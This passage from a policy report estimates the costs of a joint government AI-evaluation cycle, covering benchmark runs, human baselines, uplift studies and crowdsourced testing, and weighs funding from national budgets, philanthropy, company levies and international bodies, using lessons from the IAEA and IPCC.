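Running standard benchmarks is cheap for a government. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, has spent about $46,000 on 242 passes through its benchmarks, an average of $190 each. Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites measured costs of several hundred dollars for one pass through a common set of software repair tasks, and over $2,200 for a version that includes images. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a pass through GAIA, another agent benchmark, can cost $2,829 on a leading model.

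The cost of an evaluation depends as much on the model and agent software as on the task. In *Video2World* (2026), nine agent set-ups attempted 222 tasks for a total of about $9,700. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cost about $14 a task, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 and achieved the second-highest score. An open-weight model can be cheaper still. Kimi K3 completed all 141 runs of *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, for an estimated $398. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes another comparison, in which costs varied 33-fold between set-ups doing identical tasks. If a joint round fixed the models but let each institute choose its own agent software, the cost estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

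Repeating evaluations quickly raises the cost. ContextQA, a vendor's blog, cites an estimate of about $9,500, including the automated judge, for one evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research. At that price, testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. According to a summary on daily.dev, running enough repeats for a statistically credible result can cost at least eight times as much as a single run.

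The long cyber tests that a risk monitor most needs are priced by the token. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for input that the provider has stored from an earlier step, and $30 for output. Suppose 90% of an agent's tokens are stored input, 8% are new input and 2% are output. The average price per million tokens is then

0.90 × $0.50 + 0.08 × $5 + 0.02 × $30 = $1.45

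UK AISI's full cyber evaluation can use almost 27 billion tokens, which would cost at most about $39,000 per model at this price. Runs that finish early would reduce the cost. Raising the institute's cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens a run makes the measurement more realistic but increases the maximum cost 20-fold, from about $1,900. Without the discount for stored input, the maximum would be about $147,000. The light check of 20 million tokens costs about $29, so a monitor could afford one for every major release.

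### What it costs to involve people

To say that a model can do a 12-hour task, testers need to know that the task takes people 12 hours. Having three experts each attempt 50 such tasks at $100 an hour would cost $180,000. When the length of task that models can complete doubles, the cost of timing people on tasks at the new limit roughly doubles too, even if the models have become cheaper to run.

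Uplift studies are harder to price. The 2025 biology trial by Hong and colleagues took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, which would cost about $680,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. If the laboratory, supervisors, materials and analysis cost twice that, a similar trial would cost about $2 million in total. For a much smaller study, one stand-in is the most that UK AISI's Challenge Fund will grant to one AI security project, which is £200,000 (about $270,000) according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A useful uplift study might cost more.

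Translation costs depend mainly on how many hours native speakers need. The third joint exercise needed 2,304 translations of tasks and tools. At one hour each and $50 an hour, checking them would cost about $115,000. For each agent, having people rescore a sample of 1,800 transcripts at half an hour each would cost another $45,000. Hourly pay is lower in some countries, but running the models may cost more. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output. Providers also charge in US dollars, so a fall in the shilling would raise the Kenyan institute's costs.

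The cost of secure computing is the least certain. Ordinary rented hardware is cheap. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can do AI research, needs about $360 of processor time, plus more than $300 for using the model. *Video2World* used 286 processor-hours to score all its results. But the isolated networks, live monitoring and on-call staff that dangerous tests need probably cost far more than the processors.

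### Crowdsourced testing as a cheaper method

A monitor can also pay outsiders to do elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. In-house teams sometimes do this badly. On one hacking benchmark, the originally reported success rates were up to 40%, and a second team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks' work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes an attempt to open the job to anyone. Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, added AI tracks to two hacking competitions in March 2025 and offered $7,500 in prizes.

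In the first competition, 403 teams registered for 20 challenges over 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of them, and the best finished in the top 5%. The second had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. The best agent solved 20 and finished in the top 10%. Petrov and Volkov used the organisers' timings for human players to estimate that agents solved about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour. Collecting that much human data separately would have cost far more than the prizes.

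But the $7,500 excludes most of the work. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. Another team spent 17 hours and solved as many challenges in the first competition. The competition company Hack The Box supplied challenges and data, and Palisade's staff organised the AI tracks and entered their own agents.

Low turnout would make it hard to run competitions as a regular series. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to the first competition and none accepted, though one other start-up volunteered. Only two AI teams entered the second. Palisade supplied three of the four agents in that competition, but its software was not designed to connect to outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The agents' low scores were therefore weak evidence of what the models could do. Entrants also choose their own models and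 methods, so a better result next year might reflect a better team rather than better AI.

Crowdsourcing is a good yearly check on whether the institutes have underestimated what public models can do, and a cheap way to measure how long tasks take people. It cannot replace the scheduled tests, and organisers could hardly open unreleased models or dangerous biological tasks to the public.

### An illustrative annual budget

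The budget below covers all participating institutes combined. It includes eight general-purpose models per round, as in the illustrative calendar. Every line depends on at least one assumption.

| Cost | Low case | High case | Assumptions, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, per year | $4.0m | $18.0m | 20 people at $200,000 each; 60 at $300,000 |
| Secure computing, per year | $0.5m | $3.0m | Guesses, with no published price behind them |
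| Timing human experts, per year | $0.1m | $3.0m | 1,200 hours at $100; 20,000 hours at $150 |
| **Fixed costs** | **$4.6m** | **$24.0m** | |
| Running models, per round | $0.4m | $3.2m | $50,000 per model; $400,000 per model |
| Translation and human scoring, per round | $0.5m | $1.5m | Prices given above; twice the sample and translation time, at $80 an hour |
| Uplift study, per round | $0.3m | $2.0m | One small study; one trial like that of 2025 |
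| Review and reporting, per round | $0.1m | $0.6m | 10 outside reviewers for 5 days; 30 for 10 days; $1,000 a day plus meetings and production |
| **One round** | **$1.3m** | **$7.3m** | |
| **Year with two rounds** | **$7.2m** | **$38.6m** | |

The low case has five test teams of three people, plus five people for coordination, statistics, security, incident records and the index of biological tools. In the high case, two institutes each have five test teams of five people, and ten more people do the other work. The low cost per model covers the long cyber evaluation and some short benchmarks. The high cost per model covers five sets of tests at about $40,000 each, with both institutes running every set.

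Staff costs account for $14 million of the $31.4 million difference between the cases, more than any other item. Running models accounts for $5.6 million and uplift studies for $3.4 million. The first step toward a better estimate would be to find out how many people worked on the joint exercises.

With the same staff, one round a year would cost $5.9 million in the low case and $31.3 million in the high case, and a second round would add less than a quarter to that. An annual programme might manage with fewer people, which would make the difference larger. Still, most of the money goes on employing a competent team, whatever the interval, so cost is a weak argument against monitoring every six months.

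The low case would cost about 9% of what UK AISI had planned to spend each year before the October announcement, and the high case nearly half. The low case would take about two-thirds of CAISI's current funding, and the high case would exceed even the $28 million request. Not all of this would be new spending, since the institutes already employ testers and evaluate important releases. If they had already run the core tests on five of the eight models, the cost of running models in the rounds would fall by $0.5 million a year in the low case and $4 million in the high case. A $50,000 prize fund for crowdsourced testing would add less than 1% to either total.

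Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $17 million to $25 million a year falls between the two cases. This is weak evidence that both are the right order of magnitude, but neither estimate confirms the other because the two kinds of monitor would spend the money differently.

### Whether automation lowers the total

Automated judges already save this budget a lot of money. People score only a tenth of the 18,000 transcripts for each agent. Having them score all of them would add $405,000 per agent, or about $6.5 million a year for eight agents in each of two rounds, which would nearly double the low case. A language model could read the same 18,000 transcripts for about $4,500, assuming 50,000 tokens per transcript at $5 per million tokens.

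The saving shrinks if the judge assesses every step and tool call separately, because it then has to run many times per transcript rather than once to score the final result. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) reports that testing can easily use 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models in its products, and that the cost grows as agents take on longer tasks.

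Computing could also overtake staff as the largest cost. If models kept improving with more tokens and testers raised the token cap tenfold, to 500 million, the yearly bill for running models in the high case could rise from $6.4 million to $64 million, more than all the other lines together. Falling prices might prevent this. Breaking into UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. But evaluators have tended to build longer tests when agents become cheaper and more capable, so they may well spend the savings.

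Two techniques could lower the cost of testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies running only a sample of tasks that predicts the full score, and *EarlyEval* stops a run once software can predict its outcome. Both rely on patterns learned from earlier agents. *EarlyEval* appropriately checks its predictions on agents left out of its training data, but those predictions could still fail for a model that is suddenly much more capable. It therefore makes sense to save money when retesting older models, where testers know roughly what to expect, and to run the full set of tasks on each new model.

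Expert review is harder to cut because it grows with the number of runs. Suppose a round produces 50,000 runs and software flags 2% of them as suspicious. If each transcript takes an hour to read and reviewers are paid $100 an hour, reading those 1,000 transcripts costs $100,000, a small part of either budget. But it takes 25 weeks of one person's time, and the illustrative calendar allows four weeks for analysis. The institutes would need six or seven specialists free in the same month, when those specialists would otherwise be building the next round's tests.

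## Who should pay and how the funding can last

Staff account for most of the cost of a monitoring cycle, so the money has to arrive every year. If it stopped for a year, the team would disperse and the series would have a gap that later spending could not fill. Governments, foundations or AI companies could probably afford the whole cycle, which would cost roughly $7 million to $39 million a year. The choice among them depends mainly on who would gain influence over the findings and how suddenly the money could stop.

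| Source | Independence | Reliability | Scale | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets | Good from companies, weak from ministers | Fair, though mandates change | Ample | Strong at home, weaker abroad |
| Philanthropy | Good if no funder dominates | Weak, since priorities can shift quickly | Probably enough | Weak, since donors answer to no electorate |
| Pooled company payments | Depends on who controls the fund | Weak if voluntary, good if a law requires payment | Ample | Weak without public oversight |
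| Contributions through an international body | Good if no member dominates | Depends on a few large payers | Ample if members agree | Strongest |

### National budgets

Governments already pay for much of what a joint round needs, including the testers and secure computers at their AI institutes, and ministers answer to voters for the spending. Even at the high estimate, the joint cycle would cost about half of UK AISI's planned budget. If each member paid its own testers and added a small sum for shared work, the members could start without creating a large new organisation.

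So far, changes of government have altered the institutes' mandates more than they have cut their funding. Britain's institute opened in November 2023 under a Conservative government. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and has since announced more funding.

The American institute changed more. After helping to lead the Network's pilot under the Biden administration, it gave only some input on the cyber analysis in the second exercise, according to Adan and colleagues, and took no part in the third. By then the Trump administration had renamed it CAISI. The published records don't include a reason for its absence, but Congress continued to fund CAISI, and NIST has asked for more than twice as much for 2027. A country could therefore drop out of a joint cycle even while its institute is fully funded. To reduce that risk, governments would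 have to fund their institutes and also commit them to specific tests for several years.

Public money does not guarantee independence from companies either. Bollinger and colleagues cite research on the first AI institutes, which found that the institutes need to cooperate closely with developers to get access, but that this risks regulatory capture and makes governments less inclined to enforce rules. They would rather have several governments contribute through existing international arrangements than have one government pay directly.

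### Philanthropy and limits on each funder's share

Bollinger and colleagues would fund their outside monitor mostly through foundations that already support work on AI safety and biosecurity. These foundations have paid for technically demanding organisations before. They can plan beyond the next election and have no national interest in overlooking their own country's AI systems. If they have no ties to AI companies, the monitor can publish awkward findings without risking its income. Foundations can also act quickly, because a few trustees can approve a grant without waiting for a budget vote.

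But trustees can also withdraw support quickly, and they are not accountable to the public. Foundations that fund AI safety tend to share assumptions about which risks matter and how soon they will arrive, and these assumptions could influence what the monitor looks for. Most of these foundations are American, with a smaller group in Britain. Foundations elsewhere bring other pressures. Bollinger and colleagues mention foundations close to Gulf sovereign wealth, Chinese technology companies or European industrial policy.

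Their remedy is to limit the share of the budget that any one funder or region may provide, and to give the monitor's governing body the power to enforce the limits. They don't suggest percentages. If the limits were 20% for a funder and 40% for a region, the monitor would need at least five funders from at least three regions.

Such limits would sometimes mean refusing money. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $37.0 million in voluntary contributions to a UN climate fund in the first eight months of 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million, almost a third of the total, and four philanthropies together gave just over half. Under a 20% limit, the fund would have had to refuse about $6.9 million, mostly from Bloomberg, with small amounts from Germany and the Wellcome Trust.

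A strict limit could also cause trouble when a funder leaves. If five funders each pay 20% and one withdraws, the other four each provide 25% of what remains, so all of them exceed the limit. The monitor could avoid this by measuring shares against its planned budget instead of the money it receives.

Bollinger and colleagues would be equally cautious about company money that comes through a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants). They think such arrangements can look independent even though the monitor depends on the company just as much.

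### Pooled payments by AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, are more hopeful about company funding. They propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large American company pays its auditors. Five companies each spending $19 billion would together pay $47.5 million, more than the high estimate for a joint cycle. Payments would rise with investment, so funding for testing would grow as developers built larger systems.

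The fund would choose and pay the assessors so that no company could reward or punish the ones assessing it. Koivula and Tlaie point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed. An AI company has similar power over an evaluator if it hires the evaluator or might later offer the evaluator's staff jobs.

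An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a partial precedent because the non-profit Meridian Institute managed it at first. The fund would set requirements for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate them between companies after a set period. Rotation protects independence, but it could disrupt a series of measurements because a new team may run the same test differently. In a joint cycle, the outgoing and incoming teams should both run the test for one round.

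Pooling weakens each company's power over its own assessor, but the companies together could still pressure the fund. If payments are voluntary, companies that dislike several harsh reports can all pay less the following year. This is close to the dependence that Bollinger and colleagues see in intermediary foundations. A compulsory levy would mostly solve the problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already covers its costs with fees that financial firms must pay. An AI levy could work the same way, with a rate fixed for five years and a board chosen by a public body. It would also bind companies that refused to join voluntarily, though a foreign developer that published only open-weight models might escape it.

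Capital spending is an awkward basis for the payments. A developer that rents its computers may record the cost as a running expense and owe little, while a company that builds data centres for many purposes could argue that only a small part of its spending counts. Charging for all computing used to develop AI, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. The fund would also need savings so that it could keep monitoring models already in use if investment fell and reduced its income.

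In the longer term, Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They accept that AI disasters could be too widespread for ordinary insurance to cover well, so they also want laws that make clear who is liable for harm. Cheaper insurance would give companies a reason to keep paying for assessments, but it would not necessarily make them pay for the same tests every six months, so the fund would have to reserve part of its budget for repeating those tests.

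### Why free access and project grants are a weak foundation

AI companies also support evaluators with free computing credits and access to models. Masakhane, an African research community, used free credits from OpenAI for the Uhura benchmark, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. According to Adan and colleagues, the team controlled the design and published independently, but the providers could have ended its access. Even if a company makes no threats, researchers who will need more credits next year have a reason to avoid findings that might lead the company to refuse them.

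None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined offers long-term access that renews automatically. OpenAI decides whether to accept each new application, and research credits from Amazon Web Services run in 12-month cycles. With monitoring every six months, a 12-month credit would pay for two rounds, enough for only one comparison. None of the commercial programmes discloses specific terms on what researchers may publish.

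Bollinger and colleagues consider gifts of computing and access necessary, but want written agreements to keep companies out of decisions about priorities and publication. They are especially wary of donated computing, because a monitor that depends on a company's machines can't easily judge that company. A joint cycle could avoid much of this dependence by paying the normal price for computing. Running the models takes up only a ninth to a sixth of the illustrative annual budget, so free credits would save little while giving companies influence. But money alone can't secure early access to a model or permission to switch off its safeguards.

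Grants for single projects give evaluators more freedom than credits, but they also run out. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on time-limited resources. One of them, IrokoBench, drew on five short-term sources to test models in 17 African languages. None of the twelve projects documented a lasting combination of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI institute has the team and the mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing.

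Several of the projects still did good work. For example, Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of high-end processor time and kept control of its speech recognition study from design to publication. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and teams in richer countries may find new money more easily. But the difficulty comes from the form of funding, so it would affect a joint monitoring cycle anywhere.

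Grant committees usually look for something new, while the second round of a monitoring series is valuable because it repeats the first. Each renewal is also a chance for the series to stop. Suppose a team has a one-year grant and an 80% chance of renewing it each year. To keep going for five years it needs four renewals, and the chance of getting them all is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

With three-year grants, the monitoring would need only one renewal, so its chance of staying funded would be 80%. This calculation understates the risk of short grants because good staff may leave before a renewal decision.

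### What atomic energy and climate science can teach

Contributions through an international body are arguably the most legitimate source of funding, because many countries pay and each has a say in how the body spends the money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the IPCC raise these contributions in opposite ways.

| | IAEA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to pay | All members, by formula | None |
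| Planned size in 2026 | About €439 million | CHF 8.8 million in spending |
| Recent shortfall | €124.2 million unpaid in May 2026 | CHF 3.1 million more spent than received in 2025 |
| When money could run out | Mid-August 2026, as forecast that June | End of 2028, if contributions and plans do not change |

The IAEA's total includes €172 million for safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are keeping their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from the share each country pays at the UN. The largest payer's base rate rises from 22% to 25%, and 21 members stay at the minimum of 0.001%. To make all the shares add up to 100%, the agency multiplies everyone else's UN share by

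(100 − 25.021) / (99.965 − 22.021) ≈ 0.962

A country that pays 5% at the UN has a base rate of 4.8% at the IAEA, while a member on the minimum rate owes little more than €4,000 a year. Some members pay only 88% of their base rate towards safeguards, and 32 others make up the difference. The agency is phasing out this discount over 25 years. A joint AI fund could likewise ask Kenya for a token amount at first and raise it gradually.

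The formula settles how much each member owes, but members often pay late. In May 2026 the EU (2026) called the rise in unpaid contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "unprecedented", with members owing a sum equal to nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. A month later more than half of the members had not paid their contributions, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Late payment had also been a problem in September 2023, when World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries.

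The delays are dangerous because the budget depends heavily on two members. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann write that the United States and China are responsible for 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights after more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann say this has prevented prolonged default, but it does little to make members pay on time.

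They also criticise the main contributors for holding the regular budget flat despite inflation. Five years of 3% inflation would cut what a flat budget can buy by about 14%. Some of the same governments then paid extra for programmes they considered vital, which risks giving them too much influence over the agency's priorities. A joint AI cycle could face the same problem if members paid generously for cyber tests but underfunded the fraud tests.

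Relying on the UN's own budget would hardly be safer. The United States began a $725 million payment to the UN in August 2026, less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion it owed, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*.

The IAEA is only a partial guide to funding joint AI monitoring. It has a founding statute and supports a major treaty, so governments have strong reasons to rescue it. A joint AI cycle has no treaty behind it, and its members could leave. The Network also has ten members, compared with the IAEA's 180, so each missing contribution would probably matter more. But the cycle would need less than a tenth of the IAEA's budget, so the remaining members could replace the money more easily.

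The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, so governments can start giving without first agreeing on what each of them owes, but they can also easily stop. According to the IPCC (2026), the panel received CHF 3.8 million in 2025 and spent CHF 6.9 million, which reduced its trust fund to CHF 14.7 million. If contributions stay at that level and spending follows current plans, the fund will fall to CHF 9.7 million at the end of 2026 and CHF 3.7 million at the end of 2027, and will run out by the end of 2028.

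The loss of American funding is one reason for the decline, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The Pacific news service PINA reported that in June 2026 the panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year. Its chair, Jim Skea, still expects to have enough money for the reports planned through 2029 and told Inside Climate News that he felt no "existential angst".

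His confidence is reasonable if the panel is willing to cut its work. Its secretariat has costed three levels of spending. At the lowest, the panel would hold all its meetings online from 2027 and stop editing, translating and printing its reports. It would spend about CHF 3 million a year, less than it currently receives. The panel therefore knows what it could keep doing if more donors left.

A joint AI cycle could not copy these savings exactly. The scientists who write IPCC reports are volunteers, and most of the trust fund helps representatives of developing countries and economies in transition attend meetings. Moving meetings online saves a lot of that money, but AI testers would still need salaries and computers. A missed monitoring round would also leave a permanent gap in the series, whereas an IPCC report can still be useful if it is delayed.

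### Keeping the cycle going when a funder leaves

The safest arrangement would combine several sources, each paying for a different part of the programme, so that losing one would shrink part of the programme without ending it. Governments would pay their own institutes' testers and contribute to a small common fund for the secretariat, shared tests and members with little money. Foundations would support independent evaluators who rerun some of the tests, since these evaluators should not depend for their income on the institutes they check. If governments later introduced a company levy, it could take over much of the evaluators' funding.

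Funders of the common work should promise core funding for at least three years, and preferably five, and agree to give a year's notice before leaving. The notice period would greatly reduce the savings the cycle needs. Let B be the annual budget, s the departing funder's share, t the number of years needed to replace it, and n the years of notice. As long as n is no longer than t, the reserve needed to continue the full programme is

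R = B × s × (t − n)

Suppose the budget is $20 million a year, one funder provides 20%, and finding a replacement takes 18 months. The reserve would have to be $6 million if the funder left without notice, or $2 million if it gave a year's notice. If the funder provided 45%, the combined share of the United States and China at the IAEA, the reserve would have to be $13.5 million without notice. Limiting each funder's share therefore reduces the reserve needed and makes the cycle more independent.

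In a statement on the IAEA's 2027 budget, the EU said its governments support raising the agency's working capital to one-twelfth of its regular budget. That would cover one month's spending, or replace the contributions of a funder who paid 20% for about five months. A joint monitoring cycle would be wise to hold more, and to keep a separate reserve for an orderly closure. The IPCC's wind-down reserve is CHF 5 million.

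The rules must also allow the fund to keep unspent money. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent funds to member states even when those states had never paid the money in (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026).

Members should agree on a minimum round before they need one. It might test three general-purpose models, including two from the previous round, on the core cyber and safeguard tasks. At the prices in the low budget, eight staff would cost $1.6 million a year, secure computing $0.5 million, model runs $0.3 million, and scoring and review perhaps $0.4 million. Two minimum rounds a year would cost about $2.8 million, so a $6 million reserve could pay for two years of them even if every funder left. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, similarly has a smaller version that others can afford to run.

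Organisers could postpone uplift studies and new kinds of test until funding recovered without interrupting the core series. Cutting languages is a harder choice, because if only English were kept, the countries with the least influence would lose their results first. Organisers could instead test in English and two other languages each round, changing the pair every time, and compare each language's results with those from the last round that included it.

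Shared tools would let other members take over the work of an institute that lost its funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software. They could continue using it if Britain stopped paying for its development, though someone would have to maintain it. At least two institutes in different countries should keep secure copies of the private test questions, scoring instructions and past results. Otherwise, a single government's decision could end the series even if the other members had money to continue.

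A rotating secretariat would further reduce the cycle's dependence on one country. Members could change the host every two years and have the next host work alongside the current one for a full round before taking over. That overlap would cost a few extra salaries but preserve knowledge of how earlier rounds worked. The common fund and the contracts should belong to a separate non-profit or an existing international organisation, so they don't have to move with the secretariat. The Network's joint tests stopped after the third exercise, and no published agreement made anyone responsible for paying for a fourth. For the cycle to last, the host should be required to run at least the minimum round on the agreed date, and the fund should already hold enough money to pay for it.
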